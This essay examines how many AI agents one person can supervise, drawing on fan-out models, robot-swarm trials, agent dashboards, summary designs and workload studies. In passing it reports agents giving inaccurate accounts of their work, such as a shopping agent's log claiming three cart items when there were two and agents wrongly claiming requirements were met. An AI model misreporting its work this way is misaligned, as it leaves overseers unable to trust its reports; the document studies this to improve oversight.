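An algorithm estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from measures such as heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1 per cent, although the paper gives 3.2) were above the threshold for overload. The overload came in bursts. During the first 35 minutes of a demonstration for visitors, 16 per cent of the estimates were above the threshold. The longest spell lasted just over four minutes and came while hardly any vehicles were moving, on a day when the communications network kept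 failing. Dealing with faults seems to have been harder than commanding a large group of vehicles that worked.

The estimates include no direct measurement of visual workload, which one of the two commanders considered the largest part of the load. The headset had no eye tracker, so the visual figures came from a model of a different task. Many of the vehicles were simulated, and some sessions used only 26 to 31 vehicles. Both commanders had helped develop the system over four years, and other people changed the batteries, watched for safety and passed on instructions.

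Even if the workload figures are accurate, they don't show that one person could review 100 independent pieces of work. The vehicles were all part of one mission on one map, so the commander could give a single order to a group and look at the combined result. Most of the checking was trivial, because the objects the vehicles had to find carried printed tags that software recognised and turned into icons. Nobody had to decide whether each drone had surveyed its wall well. By contrast, a programmer reviewing 100 finished tickets at five minutes each would need more than eight hours, and she would learn little about one from reading about another.

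The commanders' experience supports this. When they couldn't rely on the software to choose vehicles, they had to pick them one by one, which was slow and prone to error. One said it left them "stuck in the mud", with no attention for anything else. The other felt "red lined" when he had to keep doing it. An operator who has to manage 100 agents individually is again bound by the limits of the fan-out equation.

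Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, extended the new fan-out model to commands for whole groups. In his experiments, large teams required such commands, but the commands made it harder to see what individual agents were doing and to redirect them. The operator of a lead agent faces the same trade-off. With four lead agents and five subagents under each, she runs 24 agents but has only four sessions to monitor. She finds out about a subagent's mistake only if it shows in the lead agent's reports.

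Adding a second operator doesn't simply double the number of agents that can be kept working either. On the last day of the exercise, both commanders ran the swarm together, each responsible for one side of the site. One found that his workload fell, but the other thought his rose because they had to talk more and work out which of them had caused something near the boundary. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, found signs that operators who coordinate may have some spare capacity, but also that a task can become saturated for several operators, as it can for one.

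### Applying the equation to AI agents

The robots in the maze didn't need anyone to review their work, since touching a target proved success. With coding agents, reading and judging the result is often the longest part of the interaction. An agent took 28 minutes on average to finish each of the five tickets, and the programmer needed 15 minutes to review each change. Dividing 28 by 15 gives a fan-out of about 1.9, or just under three agents including the one whose work she is reading. This fits the earlier finding that a third agent saved her five minutes and a fourth saved none.

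According to the equation, an operator can also raise fan-out by keeping agents running longer or by shortening her reviews. A clear ticket may let an agent run longer, though Olsen and Goodrich warn that instructions can take so long to write that the gain disappears. Evidence attached to each result and tests she trusts both shorten the review. Halving the review time of the five tickets would raise fan-out to about 3.7. Making the agents twice as fast would lower it to about 0.9, because they would finish sooner and then wait for her.

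#### Time horizon and neglect time

An agent's neglect time can be much shorter than its time horizon, the best-known measure of how long AI agents can work. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes a time horizon for each model, which is the length of task that the model completes successfully half the time. METR measures that length by how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long it takes the agent. An agent with a time horizon of 16 hours might finish a 16-hour task in one hour and then need its operator.

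The success rate matters even more. On tasks as long as the time horizon, agents fail half the time, and the operator doesn't know in advance which attempts will fail. If she wants to leave an agent alone and find good work nine times out of ten, she has to give it shorter tasks. She also has to check whether each attempt succeeded. This checking is part of the interaction time, but the time horizon doesn't measure it. So a doubling of the time horizon shows that models have become more capable, but fan-out may rise by much less.

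The two can differ widely. OpenAI said in September 2026 that over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. If each task lasts six hours and half of them need one intervention, the average stretch without help is four hours, or less if some tasks need several. An operator also can't plan to be away for four hours, because she doesn't know which agents will need her or when. The figure also excludes failed tasks, some of which may have failed because nobody noticed in time that the agent needed help.

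#### What practitioners report

Programmers give very different numbers for how many agents they can handle. Willison reports six windows, Osmani seven to ten agents, and Sumner 64 at the peak of the Bun port. Ronacher cut back on parallel agents, while Rémy Duthu went from two to a dozen.

These are anecdotes, and the people reporting them count agents differently. Some count every open session, and others count only the agents they are actively directing. They rarely say how long their agents run, how long a review takes or how many mistakes they later found. Osmani's split between background agents and ones he works with closely fits the equation, because background agents on simple tasks have long neglect times and leave him free for the ones that need him often. Sumner's 64 agents resemble Adams's swarm more than 64 separate tickets, since they were all doing one job under one set of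 rules.

Duthu went from two agents to twelve, but his attention and memory almost certainly didn't grow sixfold. If all twelve agents are doing useful work, they must need his attention less often or for less time than the first two did. Otherwise, many of them are waiting for him, as in the last row of the table, where twelve agents get no more done than eight.

Such overload probably doesn't explain why agents at Anthropic spent 80 per cent of session time waiting for people. In the queueing model, agents would be inactive that much only if one operator ran about 20 of them, with four active, one in review and 15 waiting. Sessions left open overnight are a likelier explanation.

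#### Measuring one's own fan-out

An operator can get a better estimate of her fan-out by measuring it than by relying on other people's numbers. This is easier with software agents than with robots, because the harness already records when each agent received an instruction and when it stopped. Following Olsen and Wood's method, she could spend an afternoon running more agents than she expects to need, count how many are active every few minutes, and take the average.

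Suppose she has eight agents, an average of 2.5 are active, and each runs for 20 minutes at a time. Her interaction effort is 20 / 2.5 = 8 minutes. If she thought her reviews took five minutes, the other three may have gone to choosing the next agent, remembering its task, or the delay before she noticed it had stopped. The estimate only works if the agents always have enough to do, and having eight of them will slow her down somewhat. She should also not count agents that were working on the wrong task. She can't tell this from the timestamps, so she still has to read what they did.

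## Situation awareness: what the operator needs to know and how interfaces supply it

An operator has to know which agent to look at and why it matters before she can read what that agent did. Situation awareness is a person's current understanding of what she is responsible for. Mica Endsley, an engineer who developed the concept in research on pilots, divides it into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean for one's goals, and anticipating what will happen next.

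Suppose the agent on the sales report is halfway through its 40 minutes of work when it stops to ask about closed accounts. The programmer reaches the first level when she notices that it has stopped. She reaches the second when she realises that the stop also holds up the test of the report's totals, because that test needs the finished report. She reaches the third when she works out what will fail if nobody acts. Once she answers, the agent needs another 20 minutes to finish the report. A second agent then needs 20 minutes to write the test, during which she can review the report, and she needs 15 more to review the test. If the sales department expects the new report at five o'clock, she has to answer by five past four.

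At half past three, her full picture might look like this:

| Ticket | What has happened | What it means for the others | What follows if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales report | Stopped with a question | The test of the totals can't start | The report is late unless she answers by 4:05 |
| Accented passwords | Finished, waiting for review | The account lock changes the same file | The two versions of the file drift further apart |
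| Account lock | Running | May conflict with the password change | Nothing yet |
| Help page | Finished, waiting for review | None | Nothing today |

With this picture, she can easily decide to answer the question first, then review the password change, and leave the help page until last. A sound that plays whenever an agent stops gives her only part of the information in the second column, so she could hear every alert and still start with the help page.

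Failures at the first level can cause serious delays by themselves. In Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment, problems that operators hadn't noticed caused most of the delay. Delays with coding agents are harder to interpret. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analysed logs of 4,265 sessions from 43 developers' everyday use of Claude Code and Codex. The median wait for a person's next message was 1.4 minutes, but the average was 46.7 minutes because some sessions stayed open for hours or days. Waiting for people took up 92 per cent of all session time, or 64 per cent when each wait was capped at an hour. The logs can't show whether someone who took ten minutes to reply was reading the agent's work, was in a meeting, or hadn't noticed that the agent had stopped.

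### Progress and correctness

A harness can easily record progress, such as whether an agent is running, which files it has changed and whether it has finished. The operator also needs to know whether the work is correct, which a progress display may not show. For example, a sales report that leaves out the closed accounts can still be marked "done".

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology company use Magentic-UI, an experimental Microsoft agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. Participants each ran three tasks at once and could follow the agent's trace, made up of its plan, a description of each action and screenshots. They could also change the plan or take over the browser.

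Among the attempts that ran to the end, one in nine went wrong when the task was to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, five in ten when it was to list a website's tuna appetisers, and ten in twelve when it was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

The one faulty pizza order came from a participant who had added garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items in the cart, and the participant read it and believed it, but the cart held only two. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

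People also differed on what a correct answer would be. The aquarium's prices vary by day, and the three participants who noticed this wanted to calculate the saving in different ways. One of the three also received only five of the six tuna recipes and decided that this was "probably good enough". Several participants changed their goals after seeing a partial result. No display can show in advance what will count as a correct answer, because the operator may not know exactly what she wants until she sees some results.

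### Why the operator can't read everything

An operator who tries to judge agents' work by reading all of it will fall behind. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that coding agents write between 33.9 and 46.8 tokens a second, while an adult reads about 5.3. The reading speed is based on an average of 238 words a minute for English non-fiction, converted at three-quarters of a word per token.

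The writing speeds of 33.9 tokens a second for Codex and 46.8 for Claude are medians from the logs of Zhu and colleagues, and they cover only the time the model spends generating text. The agents spent about 60 per cent of their working time waiting for tools, such as test runs, and wrote nothing during those waits. They produced 186.9 million tokens in 2,783 hours of work, an average of about 19 a second.

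| Output | Tokens per second | One agent, as a multiple of reading speed | Three agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, while generating | 33.9 | 6.4 | 19.2 |
| Claude, while generating | 46.8 | 8.8 | 26.5 |
| Both, including time spent on tools | about 19 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

The last row best reflects an operator's day. Three agents that work for an hour write about 200,000 tokens, which would take her more than ten hours to read. Some of this is reasoning that the logs store in encrypted form, so she couldn't read it. Reasoning made up 41 per cent of Codex's output. If the share is the same for all three agents, the rest would still take her more than six hours to read.

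The true figure is probably higher, because an operator checking an agent also has to look at some of what it read. In the median step, an agent wrote 214 tokens but read 875 new ones, including the output of its tools. The reading speed is also one for ordinary prose, and most people would need longer to find a fault in a page of code.

The problem can arise even in a small group. Long and colleagues mention a six-week deployment by Brian Kitano and others in which users of just three research agents couldn't manage the amount of information they received. Even when people read the information, they may miss a mistake, as the pizza order showed.

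### How developers keep track by hand

In June 2026, Long and colleagues at Microsoft Research interviewed 14 people there who regularly ran several coding sessions at once. Half were PhD students on internships, and the rest were engineers, senior researchers and managers. On average, they estimated that they did 45 per cent of their coding with parallel sessions, 49 per cent with a single session and 6 per cent without AI. They usually started another session because they were waiting for the first.

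Eight of the 14 interviewees said they ran three sessions at once, and most ran between two and four. The most they had ever had open ranged from three to eight, although one person also described sending small, separate problems to 20 sessions in the cloud. These numbers are far below the dozens that some programmers describe in public, but they are probably closer to ordinary practice, since people are more likely to write about an unusually large group of agents than about three. The interviewees were early adopters, though, so most programmers may run fewer.

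The researchers identified five practices that these developers used to stay on top of the work.

| Practice | What the developers did |
|---|---|
| Planning | Broke a goal into tasks, chose one to watch closely, and wrote down the relevant files, limits and criteria for success |
| Isolating | Divided the work so that agents wouldn't change the same files, often with separate branches or worktrees |
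| Logging | Kept files of decisions, attempts and results to read later or give to the next session |
| Observing | Arranged windows across one or more screens to see the state of every session |
| Triaging | Looked for signs that an agent had finished, got stuck or needed an answer, and decided which to deal with first |

Planning and isolating help with coordination, observing and triaging help with monitoring, and logging helps with both. Skipping any of them caused problems. One developer let sessions overlap in the same code and spent "more time later reconciling all of the differences" than working on one task at a time would have taken. Another returned to a window and could not remember or find the agent's instructions.

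Ten of the 14 people kept every active session visible at once. Some of them split a screen into two to four windows, which made the text too small to catch details. The other four people gave each agent a full screen and had to switch between agents. In both arrangements, people missed updates when they turned away even briefly.

Developers usually stepped in for one of four reasons: a finished task, a question, an error, or an unexpected delay, such as a deployment that should have taken three minutes but was still running after ten. Questions and errors needed the fastest response, but developers missed them most often. Many relied on noticing that a small animation had stopped, and sometimes discovered that an agent had been waiting for an answer.

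### ParallelPilot

Long and colleagues then built ParallelPilot, a web application that runs beside a developer's usual tools and supports all five practices. The developer first gives it her tickets and code. A language model identifies which tickets depend on the results of others and which would change the same file, then proposes a schedule for three agents, which she can edit. For the five tickets, the schedule would show that the test has to follow the report and that the two login tickets could both change the same file.

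While the agents work, the program keeps three versions of each session's history: the complete record, a medium-length account of decisions and progress, and a one-line summary. A dashboard displays the one-line summaries on cards, arranged in columns for tasks that are done, running or next. A card turns yellow and blinks when a model that reads the logs detects a question, an error or a long silence. When an agent reports that it has finished, the card turns green, but the task moves to the "done" column only after the developer confirms that it is finished. She can open the agent's window from the card to answer a question or inspect the work.

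In August 2026, 16 Microsoft employees tested ParallelPilot. All had some experience with parallel sessions, but 15 described themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced. Each person had 20 minutes to complete six tickets on one small project with ParallelPilot, and 20 minutes to complete six tickets on another with GitHub Copilot alone. The order of the tools and the project used with each varied between participants. Both projects included two tickets that changed the same file and two that had to be done in sequence.

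| Measure | Copilot alone | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| People who completed all 6 | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticed when an agent finished, stalled or needed input | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Had a clear picture of overall progress | 3.44 | 6.06 |
| Knew what each agent was working on | 4.00 | 5.06 |
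| Tracking the agents took mental effort | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Felt in control of the agents | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Interventions succeeded in redirecting the agent | 3.94 | 4.13 |

(The last six rows are participants' own ratings from 1 to 7.)

People completed 63 per cent more tickets per minute with ParallelPilot than without it, but that average includes people who struggled without it. The six to eight people who completed every ticket both ways took 12.4 minutes with ParallelPilot and 15.9 without it, a gain of about 28 per cent in tickets per minute. They were presumably the faster programmers and had less room to improve.

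It isn't clear how much of the gain came from better awareness. Participants whose ratings of planning and isolation improved most also tended to gain most in tickets completed. Improved ratings of monitoring were correlated with feeling more efficient, but had no significant link with the number of tickets. Correlations among 16 people are weak evidence, but these are consistent with the plan increasing output and the dashboard mainly making the work more comfortable.

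Participants might have gotten some of the benefit without the program. Before using it, they watched a five-minute video about it and the five practices, but they had no such introduction to working with Copilot alone. Eight people used ParallelPilot first, and six of them said they applied what they had learned when they went back to Copilot, for example by asking it which tickets would change the same file.

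#### Awareness without more control

Neither people's sense of control nor their success in redirecting agents improved significantly. With only 16 participants, the study may have been too small to detect a modest improvement, but noticing and overall progress did show large gains. Trust in the agents' output barely changed. When asked which setup made the output easier to verify, nine people saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose Copilot alone.

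One reason is that a blinking card shows that an agent needs help but not what help it needs. To redirect an agent, the developer has to understand what it has tried and where it went wrong. Some participants said that checking every window by hand had helped them keep track of this, and one described relying on the dashboard as "giving up my internal representation". Another noticed asking fewer follow-up questions and tending to just keep going. The ratings were consistent with these comments. Knowing what each agent was working on improved much less than the picture of overall progress, and the smaller improvement fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of comparisons.

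#### How far the result extends

The biggest limitation is that participants didn't have to review or merge any code. The researchers checked that each completed ticket matched a real change in the code, but they didn't measure how well participants verified the work. In the running example, six 15-minute reviews would take an hour and a half, so the experiment left out what may be the largest part of the operator's job. For an operator who also has to review code, completing tickets faster may only lengthen the review queue.

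ParallelPilot's developers ran the test themselves, with staff from their own company. They compared the whole package with Copilot, so they can't separate the effects of the plan, the logs and the dashboard. The trial may also have understated the benefits. Most participants completed all six tickets with ParallelPilot, so the results don't show how much more they could have done. Nobody had to return to a session the next day, when saved summaries should be most useful.

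Participants also rated their own awareness, but people can feel well informed and still be wrong. In a stricter method that Endsley developed, researchers freeze a simulation without warning, hide the displays and ask the operator what is happening. Researchers here could have blanked the screens halfway through and asked which agents had stopped, which tasks they were holding up and what would be late.

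### Dashboards for projects that last weeks

An operator who returns to a dozen projects after a few days needs to know how far each has got, what is blocking it and which approaches have already failed. In *Project Progress Desk*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a dashboard that shows this, used by about 30 members of their laboratory. Each project has a row with a bar showing the percentage complete, and pointing at the row brings up the obstacle and the next step. Another page shows the evidence and earlier approaches, with links to the original conversations.

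The percentage comes from a weighted checklist, which an agent drafts and a person can inspect. When another agent finishes some work, it files a short receipt stating what it counted, with supporting files. The program accepts the receipt only if the item is on the checklist and the files match the digital fingerprints recorded for them. In the demonstration, a set of experimental runs counts for 30 per cent of a project. When the number of finished runs rises from 17 to 23 out of 30, the total therefore rises by

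30 × (23 − 17)/30 = 6 percentage points,

from 58.4 to 64.4 per cent. Part of the total is only an agent's earlier estimate, which the bar shows in a lighter shade.

In one workspace, ten of the 36 projects were waiting for a decision or blocked, so their owner could start with those. A hardware project there had passed all 30 component checks but was only 25 per cent complete, because nobody had finished assembling the components and a storage fault was preventing further tests. The check results alone would have made the project look much closer to completion.

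The receipts are better evidence of progress than an agent's unsupported claim. But a matching fingerprint shows only that the file hasn't changed, and a person still has to judge whether the 23 runs tested the right thing. The weights are also a matter of judgement. If the runs counted for 10 per cent of the project instead of 30, the same six runs would add only two points. Ye and colleagues report their own daily use and have not yet compared the dashboard with an ordinary project table.

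Other interfaces for groups of agents have had only limited testing. *AgentGUI* (2026) presents an interface for observing and steering long-running agents and reports that making their activity visible was effective. However, its user study had only a few, fairly similar participants, and its steering experiment used an automated manager instead of a person.

### What summaries reveal and hide

A summary can help an operator judge one agent's result if it directs her to the right evidence. After their first study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three alternatives to Magentic-UI's long trace:

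- **Flowchart** shows the agent's main steps as boxes joined by arrows.
- **Citation** explains the answer in a short text, with phrases linked to screenshots.
- **Specification** lists the requirements that a correct answer must meet, marks the ones the agent has met, and adds the assumptions it made, such as that a family buying museum passes doesn't want to bring guests.

Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged an agent's finished answers to questions that required searching the web. They used each design to judge three answers, two wrong and one right, and could always open the full trace.

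| Design | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each design came with different questions, which may explain some of these differences. The participants' explanations are more informative. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this, because an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price at one step.

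People using Specification sometimes lost track of how the agent had reached its answer, and they went back to the full trace more often than with the other two designs. But Specification showed what the agent had failed to find. One participant said that the other designs conveyed confidence "when there really wasn't any".

#### The combined interface

For their last study, the researchers combined the requirements and assumptions with the full trace. Clicking a requirement showed the relevant text and screenshot, and a coloured mark showed whether the agent had met it, contradicted it or left it unknown. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the original trace. Half the answers were wrong, and participants had about five minutes per answer.

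| Measure | Original trace | Combined interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they accepted a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

(Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 7.)

People who caught an error did so about 40 seconds sooner with the combined interface, but the study was too small to rule out chance. When people missed an error, they were more confident in their answer with the combined interface, and this was the only effect whose 95 per cent confidence interval excluded zero.

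The published percentages and averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The small rise in accuracy with the combined interface comes entirely from two right answers that people using the original trace rejected. The combined interface therefore helped people find some errors faster, but it didn't help them find more errors.

Confidence also became a worse guide to which answers to recheck. With the original trace, people were clearly less confident about the wrong answers they accepted than about the right ones. With the combined interface, they were about equally confident in both, so feeling unsure would no longer help an operator spot the wrong ones.

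The green ticks may partly explain this. The researchers marked the requirements by hand, following the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still received a tick. In everyday use, a model would have to produce these marks and might introduce further mistakes. Participants could also search the web, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the interfaces. Several said they wouldn't put in that much effort in ordinary work.

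A summary of an agent's actions also doesn't show what the agent didn't do. The screenshots may support every fact in an answer even if the agent overlooked a better source. One participant trusted that the search had been complete and explained why: "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong."

A separate checklist for each agent may not reveal a conflict between agents. Both login agents would have passed their own checklists. The programmer could have foreseen the early lockouts only by reading the two agents' lists of assumptions together. The participants in these experiments, however, judged only one agent's answer at a time.

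## Mental workload and the cost of switching between agents

An operator with several agents can rarely judge one result without interruption. When the programmer breaks off her review of the password change to answer the question about closed accounts, she has to put one task out of her mind and recall another. A log of the afternoon would record two short periods of work, but not how hard she had to think, how tired she was afterwards, or how much of the password change she had forgotten by the time she returned to it.

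### Workload, cognitive load, fatigue and stress

Mental workload is how much a task demands of a person's limited mental capacity. It depends on the person as well as the task. For example, changing a login page takes much more mental effort for a programmer who has never opened its code than for the one who wrote it.

John Sweller, a psychologist who studied how people learn, used the term "cognitive load" in a narrower sense. Working memory can hold only a few unfamiliar items at once, and Sweller's theory divides the load on it into three parts. Intrinsic load comes from the material itself, especially how many things a learner has to consider together. Extraneous load comes from poor presentation. Germane load is the effort of building lasting knowledge.

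When the programmer reviews the account lock, for example, having to consider how it interacts with the password comparison is intrinsic load. Searching three windows for the agent's explanation is extraneous load. Working out how the whole login page fits together is germane load, because it makes her next review easier. A good summary saves her the searching, but if it also keeps her from learning how the page works, her next review may be harder. Researchers who study software development often use "cognitive load" more loosely, to mean mental workload in general.

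Fatigue is a loss of the ability or willingness to keep making an effort, and it can last long after the work stops. Stress is a reaction to demands that a person fears she can't meet. A high workload often leads to both, but each can occur without it. Watching an agent for three hours is tiring even if it never needs help, and waiting to hear whether an agent has deleted customers' records is stressful even though the operator has nothing to do.

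### How researchers measure workload

The best-known questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, a person rates six aspects of it from 0 to 100. In the original version she also looks at all 15 possible pairs of aspects and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to her workload. The number of times she picks an aspect becomes its weight. Suppose the programmer gives these answers after an hour with four agents:

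| Aspect | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 |
| Time pressure | 70 | 4 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 |
| Poor performance, in her own opinion | 40 | 2 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 |

Her score is the weighted average,

(80 × 5 + 70 × 4 + 60 × 3 + 40 × 2 + 50 × 1 + 10 × 0) / 15 = 66.

Many researchers skip the pairwise comparisons and simply average the six ratings, which would give her a score of 52 for the same hour. Scores from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same version.

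A researcher can also give the person a small secondary task, such as pressing a button whenever a tone sounds. Slower presses suggest that the main task leaves her less spare capacity. But responding to the tone also adds some work.

Physiological measures, such as heart rate and pupil size, can show changes from minute to minute without interrupting anyone. In the DARPA exercise with 100 vehicles, they revealed short bursts of overload that a single questionnaire at the end could have missed. But these measures also respond to things other than workload, such as light and physical exertion. Eye-tracking can show where attention goes. In *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue* (2026), advice from a language model drew participants' gaze from the task to the chat window. Participants earned a higher total reward with the model's help but didn't save significantly more victims.

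The last kind of measure is performance, such as the number of faults a reviewer misses. It is what an employer ultimately cares about, but it may give little warning of overload, because people can often keep it up for a while by trying harder.

These measures can disagree without any of them being wrong. If the programmer takes on a fifth agent and concentrates harder, her ratings of effort rise while her reviews stay accurate. An hour later she may stop reading carefully, and then both her effort ratings and her accuracy fall. Yei-Yu Yeh and Christopher Wickens analysed disagreements of this kind in 1988.

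*Evolving with AI* (2026) found a mismatch between survey answers and activity logs among programmers who used AI tools. In the survey, 53.2 per cent said the tools hadn't changed how often they switched context, 25.8 per cent said they switched more and 21 per cent said less. The logs showed a slight but steady increase among AI users, of about 6.4 switches a month, and a similar decrease among programmers who didn't use AI. People could easily overlook such a gradual change. They may also have counted different things, since one respondent counted every web search that AI made unnecessary as an avoided switch.

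### What happens at a switch

When the programmer moves from the password review to the sales report, she has to recall what the report was for, find out what state it is in, and stop thinking about passwords. Psychologists have studied these steps separately, mostly with much simpler tasks.

Erik Altmann and Gregory Trafton proposed in 2002 that a goal fades from memory once a person turns to something else, and that she can recover it only if she rehearsed it before switching or encounters a cue. They tested this theory on a puzzle in which people move discs between pegs. For an operator, a ticket pinned to the top of each agent's window could serve as the cue.

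An operator returning to an agent needs to know more than its goal. In most research on interruptions, the interrupted task stays as the person left it, but an agent keeps working while the operator is away. Even if she remembers perfectly what it was doing half an hour ago, she still has to find out what it has done since. Before the ParallelPilot experiment, 14 of the 16 participating developers told Long and colleagues that switching between sessions was mentally taxing, and 15 said they had difficulty reconstructing agents' decisions.

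After a switch, some of the operator's attention may stay on the previous task, an effect Sophie Leroy called attention residue. In Leroy's 2009 experiments, people worked on word puzzles and then assessed job applicants. Those who had to leave the puzzle unfinished found it harder to stop thinking about it and did worse on the assessment. Finishing the puzzle didn't always free their attention, but finishing under time pressure helped. An operator working with agents leaves many tasks unfinished, because each instruction she sends starts work she will have to come back to.

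Interruptions can make work more stressful without slowing it down. In 2008, Gloria Mark, Daniela Gudith and Ulrich Klocke had people answer a batch of emails and interrupted some of them with phone calls and instant messages. The interrupted people finished sooner, with no measurable loss of quality, but reported more stress, frustration and effort. Timing also matters. In 2004, Piotr Adamczyk and Brian Bailey found that people doing tasks such as editing a document were less annoyed when interrupted between the main steps than at other moments.

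None of these experiments involved AI agents, and most of the tasks were short and had little to do with each other. The same processes probably operate when a person switches between agents, but the experiments can't show how large the effects are in that case.

In the queueing model used earlier, an operator with four agents has about eight interactions an hour, nearly all of which involve a switch. If she spends two minutes of each interaction recalling the task and catching up with the agent, that adds up to about 17 minutes an hour. With eight agents, she has nearly 12 interactions an hour and spends about 23 minutes recalling and catching up. She probably also needs longer per switch, because more time has passed since she last looked at each agent.

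### One operator's account

In *Your parallel Agent limit*, Osmani (2026) writes that switching between agents tires him because he doesn't fully recover from one switch before the next begins. He had expected agents in the background to leave him free, but they keep producing decisions that only he can make, such as whether an error is a small setback or a sign that the agent has misunderstood the task.

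He also has to remember how far he trusts each agent. He watches a new session closely and relaxes if it goes well, but if he loses track of how well it has been going, he has to reread everything it produced. Even when no agent needs him, he stays partly alert in case one is silently going wrong. He calls this the "ambient anxiety tax". In the terms above, it is closer to stress than to workload, and a record of when he typed or read would not show it.

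Osmani's limit is three or four parallel threads of work. Beyond that, he says, a person stops reviewing carefully and starts accepting whatever the agents produce, which feels productive. He also quotes Willison, who said that running four agents in parallel left him worn out for the day by 11 a.m.

The limit seems lower than the seven to ten agents Osmani reported elsewhere, but about half of those ran in the background on easier tasks. The limit also fits the fan-out equation. For example, if he plans a two-hour session and each agent's output takes 30 minutes to review, he can manage four agents (120 / 30). This assumes that no agent interrupts him before the end, so three is a safer number. He considers task difficulty more important than the number of agents, since two hard design problems tire him sooner than four routine changes.

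### Less work overall, but demanding supervision

Surveys suggest that agents can reduce a developer's total workload while supervising them remains hard. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 83 per cent said agents had reduced their workload and 72 per cent said their tasks took less mental effort. But 63 per cent rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Half of all respondents reported both a lower workload and at least five such activities.

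The two answers don't necessarily conflict. A developer who used to spend six hours writing code may now spend two hours reviewing it, with each hour harder than before. Most respondents found it very or extremely demanding to review code they hadn't written (59 per cent), track changes across files, sessions or agents (58 per cent), and deal with uncertainty about whether the output was right and complete (57 per cent). One respondent said that moving from writing code to reviewing it "changes how engineering fatigue feels over a long work week".

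Developers who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks were also more likely to say that agents had made their work less satisfying. The correlation was moderate, at 0.34. Monitoring may make the work less satisfying, or people who already dislike the work may find monitoring harder.

Wu and colleagues wrote their own questions instead of using a validated scale such as NASA-TLX. They recruited through social media, personal referrals and a paid survey site, and discarded nearly two thirds of the 583 submissions, mostly because people had answered too quickly. Respondents can also be wrong about how much agents help. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which experienced developers believed AI tools had made them faster, although they had taken 19 per cent longer.

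In a study by Vella and Blincoe that surveyed developers over time, participants also generally considered AI assistants good for their cognitive load, according to *Beyond Productivity* (2026). *Beyond Productivity* notes that few studies have measured cognitive load during developers' everyday work with AI.

There is even less evidence on people who run several agents at once. Long and colleagues asked participants how much effort it took to track agents, but no published study seems to have measured the workload of people supervising a group of coding agents by combining a standard questionnaire with a secondary task or physiological signals. The robot experiments come closer, but their operators didn't have to judge pages of code.

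### The "brain fry" survey

The most widely reported figures come from a January 2026 survey by Boston Consulting Group (BCG) of 1,488 full-time workers at large US companies. Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) presented the results in *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*, published in Harvard Business Review in March.

The survey asked people whether using or supervising AI tools beyond what their minds could handle had ever left them mentally exhausted. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14 per cent of AI users said yes. Some described a buzzing feeling, mental fog or headaches. An engineering manager quoted in The Decoder's *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits* said, "I was working harder to manage the tools than to actually solve the problem."

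Search Engine Journal's *Marketers Report Highest Rates Of AI ‘Brain Fry,’ Report Finds* gives the most detailed account of the results, which appear below along with two figures from The Decoder.

| Workers who reported | Compared with workers who did not |
|---|---|
| AI tools that needed close oversight | 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue, 19% more information overload |
| "Brain fry" | 33% more decision fatigue, 11% higher scores for minor errors, 39% higher scores for major errors |
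| AI taking over routine tasks | 15% lower burnout scores, but no less mental fatigue |
| A manager who made time for questions about AI | 15% less mental fatigue |
| An employer that expected more output because of AI | 12% more mental fatigue |
| An employer that valued work-life balance | 28% less mental fatigue |

Among workers who reported brain fry, 34 per cent intended to leave their jobs, compared with 25 per cent of the others.

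The burnout result is the clearest evidence in the survey that AI can make work easier to bear. The researchers define burnout as emotional exhaustion from long-term stress at work and brain fry as short-term strain on attention and working memory. If an agent takes over the monthly expense forms, a worker may feel better about her job and still be mentally tired after an afternoon of checking agents' work.

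#### Limits of the survey

All the answers come from one point in time, so they can't show what caused what. Closer oversight may tire people, but tired people may also find the same oversight more demanding. People with difficult jobs may need to supervise AI more closely and would be tired even without that supervision. The largest difference in fatigue was associated with work-life balance, which has little to do with AI. Good employers may protect their staff from fatigue, or people who are unhappy at work may answer every question more negatively.

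To answer the question about brain fry, people also had to identify the cause of their own fatigue. Someone tired after a day of meetings and AI use had to decide which was responsible. And because the question was whether they had ever had the experience, a yes could mean one bad afternoon or a headache every day.

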